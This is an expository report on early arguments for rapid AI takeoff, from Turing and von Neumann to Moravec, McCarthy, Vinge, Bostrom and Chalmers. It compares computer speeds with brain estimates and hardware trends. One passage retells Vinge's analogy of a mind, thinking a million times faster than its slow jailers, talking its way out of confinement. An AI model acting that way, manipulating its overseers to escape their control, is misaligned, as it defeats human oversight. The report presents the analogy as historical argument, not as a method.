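# Computing Power, Brainpower and the Early Arguments for Rapid AI Takeoff

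## What is being compared: computers, brains and programs

In writing about artificial intelligence (AI), a takeoff is the transition from AI of roughly human level to AI far beyond it. It counts as rapid if it takes between a few days and a few years. Since 1950, writers who expect a rapid takeoff have often based their argument on a comparison between the speeds of computers and brains. Several concluded that machines would match human minds once their hardware matched the brain, and would then quickly surpass them. Critics replied that a fast computer still needs the right program. To follow the dispute, a reader needs to know how engineers measure a computer's work, how quickly computers have improved, roughly what nerve cells do, and how a program differs from the machine that runs it.

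### Operations per second

A computer does everything in very small steps, such as fetching a number from memory, adding it to another, comparing two numbers, or jumping to a different place in the program. Each step is called an instruction or, more loosely, an operation. Earlier authors rate machines in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second, so a 10-MIPS computer executes ten million instructions every second.

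More recent authors use FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second, a unit explained in Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). A floating-point operation is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers, each of which the computer stores as a set of digits and an exponent, as in scientific notation. FLOP without the "/s" is the total number of operations, so a machine that runs at a billion FLOP/s for an hour performs 3.6 trillion FLOP. MIPS and FLOP/s do not convert exactly, because many instructions involve no arithmetic and some modern ones perform many arithmetic operations at once.

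In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1998) drew on thirty years of work in computer vision to estimate how much computing power different visual tasks need. He reckoned that 1 MIPS is enough to track a white line in live video, 100 MIPS to follow a road, and 10,000 MIPS to find three-dimensional objects in clutter. Programs of the time could already find such objects on 10-MIPS machines, but they took about an hour. A machine a thousand times faster would need about four seconds. The difference matters because a robot that has to move through a room can't wait an hour for an answer.

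Speed is also only one part of computing power. A processor sits idle when it cannot store the data it needs or fetch them quickly enough. Carlsmith mentions a brain simulation by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich, who lacked the 10,000 terabytes of memory needed to store the connections and had to regenerate the simulated anatomy at every time step. Moravec thought that memory would mostly keep pace with speed, since computers had had about one megabyte per MIPS throughout their history. The early authors therefore concentrated on speed.

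### Moore's law

The case for takeoff also needs a rate of improvement, and most authors took theirs from Moore's law. Gordon Moore, who ran research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, was writing about manufacturing costs. An integrated circuit, or chip, is a single piece of silicon with many electronic components on it. Putting more components on a chip spreads the cost of the silicon and the package over more of them, but past some point too many chips come out faulty and the cost per component rises again. At any given time, therefore, there is a number of components per chip that minimizes the cost of each. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) put that number at 50 for 1965, observed that it had roughly doubled every year, and projected that it would reach 65,000 by 1975. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, he based this projection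 on five data points from 1959 to 1964.

Moore was counting components, not measuring speed or writing about intelligence. In 1975 he lengthened the expected doubling time to two years. Later authors used his name for several different trends, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom tried to clear up the confusion. In the main text of *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom 1998), he states that processor speed doubles every eighteen months, but he concedes in the notes that it is unclear exactly what the law is. He proposed restating it as exponential growth in the computing power that an inflation-adjusted dollar buys. This version is the most useful for AI forecasts because researchers can also get more computing power by running many chips in parallel.

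Measured by computing power per dollar, the trend is older than the chip. Moravec plotted the MIPS that $1,000 of machinery provided, going back to the mechanical calculators of 1900. He found that this figure rose a millionfold between 1940 and 1980, doubling every two years, then doubled every eighteen months in the 1980s and about every twelve months in the late 1990s. Small differences in doubling time greatly change a forecast. Over ten years, computing power grows by a factor of 32 if it doubles every two years, about 100 if it doubles every eighteen months, and about 1,000 if it doubles every twelve. The trend is not a law of nature, and Bostrom did not trust it to predict much more than fifteen years ahead.

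### Neurons and synapses

The other side of the comparison is the brain, which contains around 100 billion neurons, cells that specialise in sending and receiving signals. In Carlsmith's description, a neuron receives signals mostly through branching extensions called dendrites and sends them along a single long fibre called the axon. The signals it receives raise or lower the voltage across its membrane. If the voltage reaches a threshold, the neuron fires, sending a brief electrical pulse, or spike, down the axon to its endings. There the spike can trigger the release of chemicals that cross a narrow gap to the next neuron and change its voltage. The junction between two neurons is called a synapse, and Moravec estimated that a human brain has 100 trillion of them.

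Synapses differ in how strongly they affect the receiving cell, and some make it less likely to fire. Neuroscientists often summarize a synapse's effect as one number, the synaptic weight. A synapse's weight changes with the recent activity of the two cells it connects, and much of what a brain learns seems to be stored in these changes.

We can't directly measure a brain's speed in MIPS or FLOP/s, so we have to estimate it, for example by counting the signals that pass through synapses each second, or by finding a program that does the same job as one patch of nerve tissue and scaling up to the whole brain. In this report, a brain estimate is a figure for the operations per second that a computer would need to do what a human brain does. Hardware parity is the moment when a computer's speed equals a given brain estimate. Brain estimates date back to the 1950s and differ by large factors.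 As Carlsmith points out, they require only that enough arithmetic could get the same tasks done, not that neurons literally do arithmetic.

Neuroscientists know the parts of the brain far better than they know what its circuits compute. The roundworm *C. elegans* has just 302 neurons, and researchers have had a map of their connections since 1986. When Carlsmith wrote in 2020, still nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like the real one across a wide range of situations.

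### Hardware and algorithm

Hardware is the physical machine. An algorithm is the procedure it follows, and a program is an algorithm written in a form the machine can run. How long a job takes depends on both the hardware and the algorithm.

Suppose a computer has to find one name in a list of a million. It can start at the top and check each name in turn, which takes up to 1,000,000 steps. If the list is in alphabetical order, the computer can instead look at the middle name, discard the half that can't contain the name it wants, and repeat with the half that remains. About 20 halvings reduce a million names to one, because 2 to the power of 20 is 1,048,576.

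On a machine that performs a million steps a second, the scan takes up to a second and the halving search about 20 millionths of a second. The better algorithm is worth a factor of 50,000. To get the same gain from hardware, the owner would have to wait for between 15 and 16 doublings of speed, or about 23 years at eighteen months each. The gap also widens with the size of the problem: for a list of two million names, the scan takes twice as long and the halving search needs one extra step. (Somebody does have to sort the list first. That is a big job, but it pays for itself if people search the list often.)

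Both methods find the name, so the algorithm here only affects how long the search takes. For other tasks, such as holding a conversation, programmers for decades had no algorithm that worked well at any speed. People can write a program line by line, or a computer can produce one by adjusting millions of numbers until the program's output fits a large set of examples. Carlsmith counts these trained models as software too. Training them takes a great deal of computation, which is one reason hardware problems are harder to separate from software problems in modern AI than in the search for a name.

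### Three claims

The early case for rapid takeoff consists of three claims, and authors often make them in one breath.

The *parity claim* is that machines will think when their speed matches the brain's. Moravec is its best-known advocate. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, an online preview of his book, Moravec (1998) wrote that the growth of computing power determines how soon intelligent machines arrive. His evidence was that new abilities had appeared as hardware improved. Good programs for reading printed text appeared at the end of the 1980s, when widely available computers reached 10 MIPS, and programs that could learn unusual typefaces from examples followed once computers had passed 100 MIPS. In a weaker form of the claim, brain-like speed is necessary but may not be enough. The science-fiction writer and mathematician Vernor Vinge leaned towards this form. In *The Coming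 Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) thought it probably foolish to expect human-equivalent machines before the hardware was as powerful as a brain, and he expected the software to take longer still.

The *speed claim* is that a mind on faster hardware will outthink humans. Vinge asked readers to imagine being imprisoned in their own house by jailers who thought a million times more slowly. The prisoner could think for a year in about half a minute of the jailers' time, and Vinge had little doubt that the prisoner would talk his way out. He called this advantage "weak superhumanity", though a more common term is speed superintelligence. It is weak because only the speed of thought has changed. Vinge doubted that a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years of dog time, would reach a single human insight.

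The *growth claim* is that such minds will improve their own hardware ever faster. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) gives a compact version that he credits to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff. In this version, computing speed doubles every two years and human-level AI takes over processor design. Once the AI designers run on the faster chips they have designed, they think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year instead of two. Chalmers calls this a speed explosion and distinguishes it from the intelligence explosion that the statistician I. J. Good described in 1965, in which machines design *smarter* machines. He notes that either could happen without the other.

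The parity claim is about how the first machine mind comes to exist. The speed and growth claims assume that mind is already running and concern what faster hardware would do for it, so someone can hold them without the parity claim. Chalmers, for example, regarded software as the biggest bottleneck, considered hardware trends a poor guide to dates, and said he would be surprised by human-level AI within three decades. Yet he took seriously the argument that, once such AI existed, speed and intelligence might both climb far beyond the human range. Someone could also hold the parity claim without the other two. Machines might begin to think on the very day of hardware parity, then stay at human pace because chips stopped improving.

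The growth claim in turn depends on much of the speed claim, because machine minds can shorten the next round of chip design only if running faster helps them design. It also requires that they be good at designing chips and that thinking take up most of the time needed to make a better chip.

Bostrom's paper shows how easy it is to confuse the claims. He estimates when supercomputers will reach the capacity of a brain and argues that neuroscience could supply the software in perhaps fifteen years. He then argues that superintelligence would soon follow, because faster processors would speed up a finished AI even if nobody improved its program, and because AIs would help to build better AIs. The hardware dates alone give no reason to believe the claims about software or superintelligence, so Bostrom has to argue for those separately.

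### Two senses of "mind"

The word "mind" has two meanings in this literature. It can mean competence, the ability to do intellectual work such as proving theorems, planning or designing a circuit. It can also mean an inner life, in which the machine really understands what it is doing and has experiences. A machine might conceivably have the competence without the inner life.

Arguments about takeoff require only that machines be competent, not conscious, because a machine with no mind could still design better processors. Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, including scientific creativity and social skills, and he expressly leaves open whether it is conscious. Chalmers similarly stipulates that intelligence, for his argument, is a matter of behaviour alone. He can therefore set aside the philosophers John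 Searle and Ned Block, who argued that even a perfect emulation of a brain might have no mind. An argument that no computer could ever match human *performance*, however, would rule out a takeoff if it were correct.

### Measuring a takeoff

People who agree on what a takeoff is may still disagree about how long it lasts. Vinge (2005), in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, distinguished a soft takeoff, which lasts years and may have no clear beginning or end, from a hard takeoff, which might be over in less than 100 hours and come without obvious warning. Bostrom, in his later book *Superintelligence*, divided takeoffs into slow (decades or centuries), moderate (months or years) and fast (minutes to days). Here "rapid" means anything from days to a few years, which includes some takeoffs Vinge would call soft.

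Forecasters also disagree about when takeoff begins and ends. Bostrom's book measures it from human-level AI to superintelligence. A report on takeoff speeds from Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation that also published Carlsmith's study, starts earlier, when AI could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and ends at 100 per cent. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) forecasts a series of milestones, including the full automation of coding and then superintelligence. All of these milestones are defined by what AI can do, not by operations per second. The choice of milestones can determine whether the same events count as a fast or slow takeoff. If AI took ten years to get from 20 to 100 per cent of cognitive tasks and another month to reach superintelligence, the takeoff would last ten years by Open Philanthropy's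 definition and one month by Bostrom's.

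## The first comparisons, 1950 to 1976

### Turing on storage and speed

The British mathematician Alan Turing made one of the earliest comparisons in 1950, in the paper that introduced the imitation game, now called the Turing test. In the game, a machine must answer typed questions well enough that an interrogator mistakes it for a person. Near the end of the paper, Turing asked what a machine would need to play well, beginning with storage, measured in binary digits, or bits. Estimates of the brain's capacity ranged from 10 billion to a million billion bits. Turing favored the lower figures and believed that the higher kinds of thinking use only a very small fraction of this capacity, while visual impressions probably fill most of it. He would have been surprised if the machine needed more than a billion bits, at least to play against a blind man. For comparison, he put the eleventh edition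 of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* at two billion bits, and he considered a store of 10 million bits quite feasible with 1950 techniques.

Turing worried even less about speed. The parts of a computer that correspond to nerve cells already worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells do, and he counted this as a margin of safety. The remaining problem was "mainly one of programming". He could write about a thousand digits of program a day, so he reckoned that sixty people working steadily for fifty years might finish the job if they threw nothing away. That comes to about 1.1 billion digits, close to the billion bits he had just allowed the machine. He wanted a quicker method, so he suggested writing a program for a child's mind and then educating it. He hoped that a child's mind would contain little mechanism and plenty of blank paper.

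Turing thus expected adequate hardware soon and thought the program was the hard part, which is nearly the opposite of the parity claim. But his speed comparison is incomplete because it compares one component with one nerve cell and ignores how many of each there are.

### Von Neumann on numbers and size

The mathematician John von Neumann compared the number and speed of the parts in brains and computers. During his final illness he was preparing lectures on computers and the nervous system, which were published after his death as *The Computer and the Brain* (1958). Understanding Society's *Von Neumann on the brain* (2015), a commentary on his work, gives his estimates as 10 billion neurons against 10,000 components in a computer, and 5 milliseconds for a neuron to act against a thousandth of a millisecond for a component. If we multiply the number of parts by their speed, the brain performs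 2 trillion actions a second and the computer 10 billion, so the brain is 200 times faster overall even though each neuron is 5,000 times slower than a component.

In *The Computer and the Brain*, von Neumann compared neurons with vacuum tubes and transistors by size and power consumption. A neuron took up about a ten-millionth of a cubic centimetre, while a vacuum tube or transistor, with its share of the surrounding space, took up 10 to 100 cubic centimetres. A neuron used about a billionth of a watt and a transistor perhaps a tenth of a watt. Neurons were therefore better on both measures by a factor of 100 million to a billion. Allowing for the time a neuron needs to recover after each pulse, he estimated that the artificial components were 10,000 to 100,000 times faster. He divided the first factor by the second and concluded that nerve tissue performed about 10,000 times as many actions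 per second as machinery of the same size or power consumption.

Von Neumann drew conclusions about design from this comparison but gave no dates. He argued that large natural systems should do many things at once because they have many slow parts, while artificial ones should do things one after another because they have few fast parts. He also noted that one arrangement can't always replace the other. Some steps need the results of earlier steps, so even a million processors can't carry them out simultaneously, and a machine that works through a parallel job step by step needs extra memory for the intermediate results. A single number comparing brain and machine is therefore valid only if parallel and serial work are interchangeable, and he said they are not entirely so. The same caveat applies to every later estimate that reduces the brain to one number.

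Two of his other remarks show how uncertain the numbers were. He wrote that if a neuron responds to particular combinations of its synapses, the synapse is the component to count, which raises the total by a factor of 10 to 100. For memory, he assumed that every neuron takes in 14 bits a second for sixty years and that the brain never truly forgets anything, which gave 280 billion billion bits. That is 280,000 times the top of the range Turing had quoted eight years earlier.

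In their introduction to the second edition, the philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland attributed the brain's performance partly to its being an analogue machine, which works with continuously varying quantities. Understanding Society argues that they overstate the importance of this in von Neumann's account, since von Neumann treats the presence or absence of a nerve pulse as a binary 1 or 0. He acknowledged that real neurons may be more complicated. Hans Moravec adopted the same simplification eighteen years later, and his argument depended on it more than von Neumann's did.

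### Moravec's two calculations

In the mid-1970s Moravec was a student at Stanford, working on a program that used a television camera to steer a vehicle past obstacles. AI laboratories usually used Digital Equipment Corporation's PDP-10, and the model he had in mind executed about a million instructions per second (1 MIPS). In *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence*, Moravec (1976) argued that progress in AI had been disappointing because such machines were about a million times too slow. He reached this figure in two ways.

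He first calculated how much processing human vision requires. The human optic nerve has about a million fibres, so he treated its signal as a picture of a million pixels. In the retina, a thin layer of neurons applies one simple operation, such as picking out edges, to the whole picture. The part of the brain's surface that handles vision is about a thousand times as thick as one such layer, so he supposed that it applies a thousand operations. The eye can process about ten pictures a second. This gives 1,000 × 10 = 10,000 operations a second, each on a million-pixel picture.

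Moravec knew that one of these operations, a tightly hand-coded filter, took a PDP-10 at least 10 seconds on a picture of 256 by 256 pixels. That is about a sixteenth of a million pixels, so a full million would take 160 seconds. The gap is therefore 10,000 × 160, or 1.6 million. Because a program might not have to apply every operation to every part of every picture, he then cut the figure by about a factor of ten, to 100,000 PDP-10s.

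The second calculation used information theory. Moravec wanted a measure of computing that would work for any system, and he started from the observation that a stationary rock does little computing because it is so predictable. If a system can move to any of N equally likely states in t seconds, he defined its compute power as

compute power = log₂ N / t bits per second.

In one microsecond a PDP-10 could execute any of 2⁵ instructions, using one of 2⁴ accumulators (fast storage slots in the processor) and one of 2¹⁸ memory locations. That made 2²⁷ possibilities, so the machine had a compute power of 27 bits per microsecond, or 27 million bits a second. But different sequences of instructions often have the same outcome. Moravec supposed that the order of the million instructions in a second never matters, so he subtracted log₂ of 1,000,000 factorial, about 18.5 million bits, which left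 8.5 million. He then added a small amount for data arriving from disks and settled on a maximum of 10 million bits a second.

Moravec assumed that the brain has 40 billion neurons, each either firing or not and able to switch once a millisecond. They have 2 to the power of 40 billion possible states. The base-2 logarithm of that number is 40 billion, which gives 40 billion bits per millisecond, or 40 trillion bits a second. He called this about a million times the PDP-10's maximum, although his own figures give a ratio of four million.

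The two results agree less closely than they seem to, since the first is for vision alone and the second for the whole brain. Moravec himself pointed out a bigger problem with the second. He counted everything the brain's parts could do, but only what the computer could do with one stream of instructions. A processor made of 100,000 devices that each switch in 100 nanoseconds has a potential of a trillion bits a second if engineers rewire it for every task. On that count the brain is only 40 times ahead. Moravec defended his method by arguing that rewiring would greatly increase programming time. That is a fair point about convenience, but most of the millionfold gap still came from how people chose to use the hardware.

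His other assumptions matter too, and most of them could fail in a way that moves the answer by a calculable amount.

| Assumption | Result if it is false |
|---|---|
| *Vision:* the visual cortex does a thousand retina-like operations on each picture | With only 100, the gap falls from 1.6 million to 160,000. More demanding operations would widen it. |
| *Vision:* one operation costs the PDP-10 160 seconds | A better algorithm shrinks the gap by whatever factor it saves. |
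| *Vision:* skipping unneeded work saves about a factor of ten | If it saves a factor of a thousand, the gap is 1,600. |
| *Information:* all processing happens in neurons and their connections, and none in chemical codes inside cells | The brain does more than the estimate allows, by an unknown amount. |
| *Information:* the brain uses its neurons efficiently | If nine-tenths of the activity is redundant, the gap is ten times smaller. |
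| *Information:* a neuron is a simple on-off switch | If synapses are the real components, von Neumann's correction makes the gap 10 to 100 times larger. |
| *Information:* a neuron can switch every millisecond, with both states equally likely | If it fires ten times a second on average, the information formula gives 81 bits a second per neuron instead of 1,000, and the gap is 12 times smaller. |
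| *Information:* there are 40 billion neurons | With 100 billion, a figure that appears elsewhere in the same essay, the gap is 2.5 times larger. |

The millisecond is close to a physical limit. According to Nautilus' *Why Is the Human Brain So Efficient?*, neurons fire at most about 1,000 times a second, so Moravec was estimating what a brain could do at its maximum firing rate. The errors do not all push the estimate in the same direction, however, and a forecaster who believes in exponential progress can tolerate them. If computing gets ten times cheaper every five years, a brain estimate that is 100 times too low delays hardware parity by only ten years.

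### A brain for a million dollars

Moravec read that rate off his price chart, which ran from the $100 transistor of 1951 to the $5 pocket calculator of 1976, whose transistors worked out to a twentieth of a cent each. He also noticed that prices fell faster whenever a product reached a mass market, sometimes by a factor of 100 in five years. This had happened with transistor radios in the early 1960s and was happening again with calculators and digital watches. He expected cheap processors to go into stoves, washing machines and cars, so he predicted that the cost of computing would fall a hundredfold over the next five years and tenfold over the five after that.

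By Moravec's account, $1,000 in 1976 bought a small computer somewhat less powerful than a PDP-10. A million of these would have matched his estimate of the brain's computing power and cost a billion dollars. A thousandfold fall in price would reduce that to a million dollars, and Moravec concluded that human equivalence would be within reach in ten years.

Separate computers are not much use for this, so he spent a good part of the essay on connecting them. His design extended a sorting network by the engineer K. E. Batcher so that any processor could send a message to any other, while the cost per processor grew only as the square of the logarithm of their number. He also sketched versions of two programming languages that would split a job among the processors, but admitted that the sketches were not fully worked out. Von Neumann's caveat that some steps have to wait for earlier ones becomes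 a practical problem here, because a programmer with a million processors won't necessarily have a million pieces of work that can run at once.

Energy looked like a smaller obstacle than it had in the 1950s. The transistors von Neumann considered used about 100 million times as much power as neurons. Moravec calculated that the latest circuits could handle about as many bits per unit of energy as neurons could.

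### "With enough power anything will fly"

Moravec used an analogy with flight to explain where the program would come from. Birds, bats and insects flew long before people did, which showed that flight was possible. It was very difficult without a high enough ratio of power to weight, as Samuel Langley had found with his steam-powered aircraft, but with enough power even a shingle will fly. Designers could best refine their aerodynamics after some experience with mediocre aeroplanes, and within a few decades their aircraft far surpassed the birds. Moravec thought AI researchers were trying to design the perfect program from first principles because they lacked computing power, like aeroplane designers without an engine.

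He noted that intelligence, like flight in birds and bats, had evolved separately in vertebrates and molluscs. As an example of mollusc intelligence, he described a film in which an octopus, after much probing and retreating, pulled the cork from a fishbowl to get at the lobster inside. He argued that if evolution had produced intelligence more than once by trial and error, building it might be easier than people assumed.

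The analogy with flight makes a good case that power is necessary and that experiments teach designers a lot, but it doesn't show that power is enough. A shingle with a big engine leaves the ground, but nobody can steer it. Experiments in programming may also be harder to learn from, because a bad method on a fast computer may only produce a wrong answer sooner, whereas everyone can see whether an aeroplane has flown.

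Moravec explained how more computing power would lead to better programs. Researchers could try out competing methods that were too slow to test on existing machines. Compilers, the programs that translate human-readable code into machine instructions, could use more computation to produce efficient code with less human effort. Stronger versions of programs such as MACSYMA, which did symbolic mathematics, would speed up theoretical work. He expected these gains to improve "the very systems being used, causing more speedup". The intermediate programs would be clumsy but would help to improve themselves, eventually becoming as good as anything theorists could design, and sooner. This early argument resembles the growth claim, but it starts well below human level and gives no rate of improvement, so a reader can't tell whether the process would take off or die out.

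The essay ends with a section titled "Bombast", in which Moravec complained that many of AI's leading figures wanted the subject to resemble theoretical physics, where someone finds the laws of intelligence and the machines are then easy to build. He attributed this partly to scientific snobbery. He also suspected that people avoided discussing computing power because admitting the shortage might make AI look impractical and cost them funding.

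### McCarthy's reply

One of those leading figures was Moravec's adviser, John McCarthy, who had helped organize the 1956 Dartmouth summer project on AI. McCarthy (1976) responded in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec*, which comes from a file dated 29 May 1976, seventeen days after the date on the essay. He doubted Moravec's conclusions in general. He saw no guarantee that the current ideas in AI would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the existing processing power, a thousand times what Moravec asked for. He also thought that existing computers could achieve human-level intelligence, and perhaps human-level vision, if programmed well enough.

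The first objection is that more power may not be sufficient, and the second is that it may not be necessary. Either could be right without the other. McCarthy then conceded that the shortest path to AI might well include the millionfold increase. He didn't object to buying faster computers, but he disagreed about what the field lacked.

He was unimpressed by the evidence from animals, pointing out that evolution could not reach every possible design, so animals' use of nerve nets was no argument for using them in machines. He added that most of evolution's two billion years had apparently gone into very simple organisms, perhaps even ones that predated sexual reproduction. He called Moravec's claim that "there are known brute force solutions to most AI problems" simply false.

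To show why, McCarthy used Moravec's arithmetic to propose a test. If full human vision takes a thousand operations per picture and each operation takes 160 seconds, a PDP-10 can process one picture completely in 160,000 seconds, or about 44 hours. He remarked that Moravec had already used several times that much computer time. The newer KL-10 should take 32,000 seconds, just under nine hours. Anyone who knew a brute-force solution to vision could therefore demonstrate it on a single picture by running the computer overnight.

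This is the best argument in the exchange because it doesn't depend on computer speed. A slow computer with the right program still produces the right answer, but later. McCarthy also called for a larger reduction in the estimate of computing needed, since not every operation has to be applied everywhere, and this would have shortened the wait further.

Parts of the revised essay, *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (Moravec, 1978), read like a reply. Moravec kept the sentence about brute-force solutions and his tenfold discount, but added an example from his own work. His vehicle program needed several minutes for each camera frame. To find out whether a change had helped, he often had to process tens of frames, which took hours. Many promising ideas would have slowed the program by another factor of 10 or 100, so a run would have taken days or weeks. This is good evidence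 that slow computers delay the search for a program, but it doesn't meet McCarthy's test, because a researcher who has to run many experiments to find a method doesn't have a known solution yet.

Moravec's argument was stronger for chess, which computers could play by brute force, searching through possible moves and countermoves. In the same essay he reported that a Northwestern University program had won the Minnesota Open in March 1977 on a computer about 20 times as fast as those previously used for chess. McCarthy could accept this result and still maintain his point about vision, because nobody had shown an equivalent method for it.

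McCarthy later made a joke of his position. *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004) gives the missing theoretical breakthroughs as "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins". A 1978 version, quoted in Guillén Torres's *The True Father of Artificial Intelligence*, puts the requirement at 1.7 Einsteins, two Maxwells, five Faradays and the funding of 0.3 Manhattan Projects. All the people named are physicists, which fits the model of AI research that Moravec had complained about, although the Manhattan Projects suggest that McCarthy saw a need for money as well as genius. He did not change his mind about hardware. In *Basic Questions*, a later set of questions and answers about AI, McCarthy acknowledged that some people thought much faster computers were necessary, but he thought the computers of thirty years earlier had been fast enough "if only we knew" how to program them.

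### What would have settled it, and what had happened by 1986

Moravec's forecast had two parts. The first was about price, and anyone could check it in 1986 by seeing how much computing a million dollars bought. The second was that human-level programs would follow once researchers had enough computing power. Confirming this would have required researchers with a machine as powerful as the brain to reach human-level vision and reasoning mainly by scaling up and refining existing methods. Years of failure on such a machine would have been strong evidence against it.

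That same failure, on a machine a million or even a billion times faster than a PDP-10, would have confirmed McCarthy's doubt about the ideas of the time. A single human-level program running on a 1976 computer would have proved his more daring claim, that such a machine was fast enough. That claim is very hard to refute, because failing to find such a program doesn't show that none exists. New ideas arriving together with a huge increase in computing power would satisfy both men, and modern machine learning looks a lot like this.

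None of this had happened by 1986. Moravec recalled in 2004 that AI and robotics researchers were still using 1-MIPS computers in the mid-1980s. The price of that much computing power had fallen from about a million dollars in the 1970s to tens of thousands for a workstation. This 10- to 100-fold drop in roughly a decade at best matches the long-run trend on his price chart, and is well short of the thousandfold drop he had predicted. His 1976 forecast implied that the power of a PDP-10 would cost about a dollar by 1986. The comparison is a little unfair because a workstation's price includes a screen and other equipment, but these can't account for a factor of 10,000 or more.

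Moravec remembered the original plan as an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme, costing a few billion dollars over about ten years. In the 1976 text, the processors would cost a billion dollars if bought at once, or a million after a ten-year wait. Nobody took up the billion-dollar option. By the end of the 1970s Moravec could see that there would be no Apollo project for AI, and by the mid-1980s he thought even a supercomputer for AI research was unlikely.

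The price forecast failed, but the argument about programs went untested. There was no machine on which to test Moravec's idea that computing power would lead to the programs, and nobody had written the program that McCarthy believed a small computer could run. Moravec kept his idea but redid the calculation for a book, starting from the known functions of the retina. He now asked when a $10,000 computer would match the brain's computing power, rather than when a big project could afford that much.

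## Dates for hardware parity, 1988 to 2020

### From a brain estimate to a date

Anyone with a brain estimate and a steady rate of hardware progress can calculate a date for hardware parity. The brain estimate divided by the speed of present computers gives the factor by which they fall short, and the base-2 logarithm of that factor is the number of doublings still needed:

years to parity = doubling time × log₂(brain estimate / present speed)

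Bostrom used Moravec's estimate that the brain performs 100 trillion (10¹⁴) operations per second. The fastest supercomputer of December 1997 performed 1.5 trillion, so it was 67 times too slow, a gap of just over six doublings. If speed doubled every twelve months, computers would reach parity about six years later, at the start of 2004. If it doubled every eighteen months, they would take nine years, until early 2007. Bostrom's own range was 2004 to 2008. He warned that AI researchers might wait up to another decade for access to a machine that fast.

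The date also depends on how much the computer may cost. A $1,000 personal computer costs a ten-thousandth as much as a $10 million supercomputer. If both provide the same computing power per dollar, the personal computer needs 13.3 doublings to match the supercomputer's current power, which takes 20 years at eighteen months each. "Parity in 2010" and "parity in 2030" can therefore be the same forecast for computers at two different prices, which readers of Moravec's first book have sometimes missed.

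### What *Mind Children* forecast

In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec replaced his earlier calculations with one based on the retina. He estimated that a computer would need a billion operations per second to do the retina's work, and scaled this up by the number of neurons to ten trillion (10¹³) for the whole brain. In a later essay, *The Universal Robot*, he described this as the power of ten thousand Cray 2s, which were among the world's leading supercomputers. *Mind Children* projected that, if the historical trend continued, a $10 million supercomputer would reach that speed before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer would do so by 2030.

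The book's 2010 date was for hardware with human-level computing power, and only in a very expensive machine. It predicted machines that match humans in reasoning, perception and action in about forty years, or around 2028, close to its date for human-level computing power in a personal computer. Some later readers, including the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who rejects this way of dating AI, have taken the book to predict human-level AI in 2010. The misreading is understandable, because Moravec believed that computing power set the pace of AI and often switched between discussing the two with little warning.

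The supercomputer forecast came true early. Moravec reported in 2004 that several supercomputers had already passed ten trillion operations per second, and that Virginia Tech had just done it for about $6 million by connecting 1,100 dual-processor Macintoshes. None of these machines was available for robotics, so they are little evidence of what roboticists could have done with them.

### The 1992 workshop

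Specialists disagreed about how powerful the brain was. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, describes an August 1992 workshop on how to build a machine that thinks, held by the supercomputer maker Thinking Machines. Most participants accepted Moravec's view that hardware parity was ten to forty years away, or between 2002 and 2032. One minority thought the largest computers of 1992 were within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Another suspected that single neurons compute far more than people generally believed, and that computers might therefore fall short of the brain by a factor of ten billion.

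At eighteen months per doubling, a thousandfold increase in computing power takes 15 years, and a ten-billionfold increase takes 50. Vinge thought that in the second case, hardware might never match the brain's computing power. He expected that further hardware progress would eventually require automated design, and that if machines were still too weak to do the designing, progress would level off before they reached parity.

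### Scaling up from the retina

Moravec published his best-known estimate in 1998. The retina has about 100 million neurons, and each of the million fibres leading from it to the brain reports on one patch of the image, signalling an edge or some motion there. Moravec treated this as a million detections, repeated about ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for one such detection, so

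1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 per second = 1 billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS.

Moravec took the brain's volume, 1,500 cubic centimetres, to be about 100,000 times that of the retina. That gives 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second, for the whole brain. The 1988 estimate was ten times lower because it scaled by neuron count. He switched to volume because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina.

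The ratio of volumes is rough. Moravec describes the retina as less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick. At those upper limits, its volume would be 0.05 cubic centimetres, and the brain would be only 30,000 times larger.

Anders Sandberg, a researcher in computational neuroscience, raised a deeper objection in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998). The retina is a highly optimized, flat and repetitive structure, while the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network, so the retina may be a poor guide to the cortex. He also preferred to scale by neuron count, which makes the brain 1,000 to 10,000 times the size of the retina. Sandberg concluded from this that Moravec's estimate might be ten to a hundred times too small, but he had the direction wrong, because a smaller ratio than Moravec's gives a lower estimate for the brain. His separate calculation, from the links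 between groups of cortical neurons, gave a higher estimate than Moravec's, at 10¹⁶ operations per second.

Moravec replied that evolution can make one large neuron as easily as two small ones with the same material and energy, so volume should track computation better than neuron count does. He conceded that the retina might do more computation per unit of volume than other neural tissue, because vision is important and the retina has to be thin, or less, because it also has to be transparent. Two years later, in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, Moravec (2000) called estimating the brain's computation from the retina's a "risky extrapolation" that would have to serve until something better came along.

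The estimate also depends on very efficient software. Spread over 100 billion neurons, 100 million MIPS is 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron, and Moravec admitted that this probably isn't enough to simulate a real one. He assumed instead that programs would reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons do together. Such programs existed for edge detection, but nobody knew what the groups were doing in most of the brain, so nobody could write efficient programs to replace them.

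### Deep Blue as a check

Moravec tested his estimate of the brain's computing power against chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. Chess programs on ordinary computers needed about 16,000 instructions per position, so Deep Blue's special chips did the work of a general-purpose computer of about 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of Moravec's estimate. He found it plausible that Kasparov's brain worked at one-thirtieth efficiency when playing chess, and concluded that the match supported the estimate.

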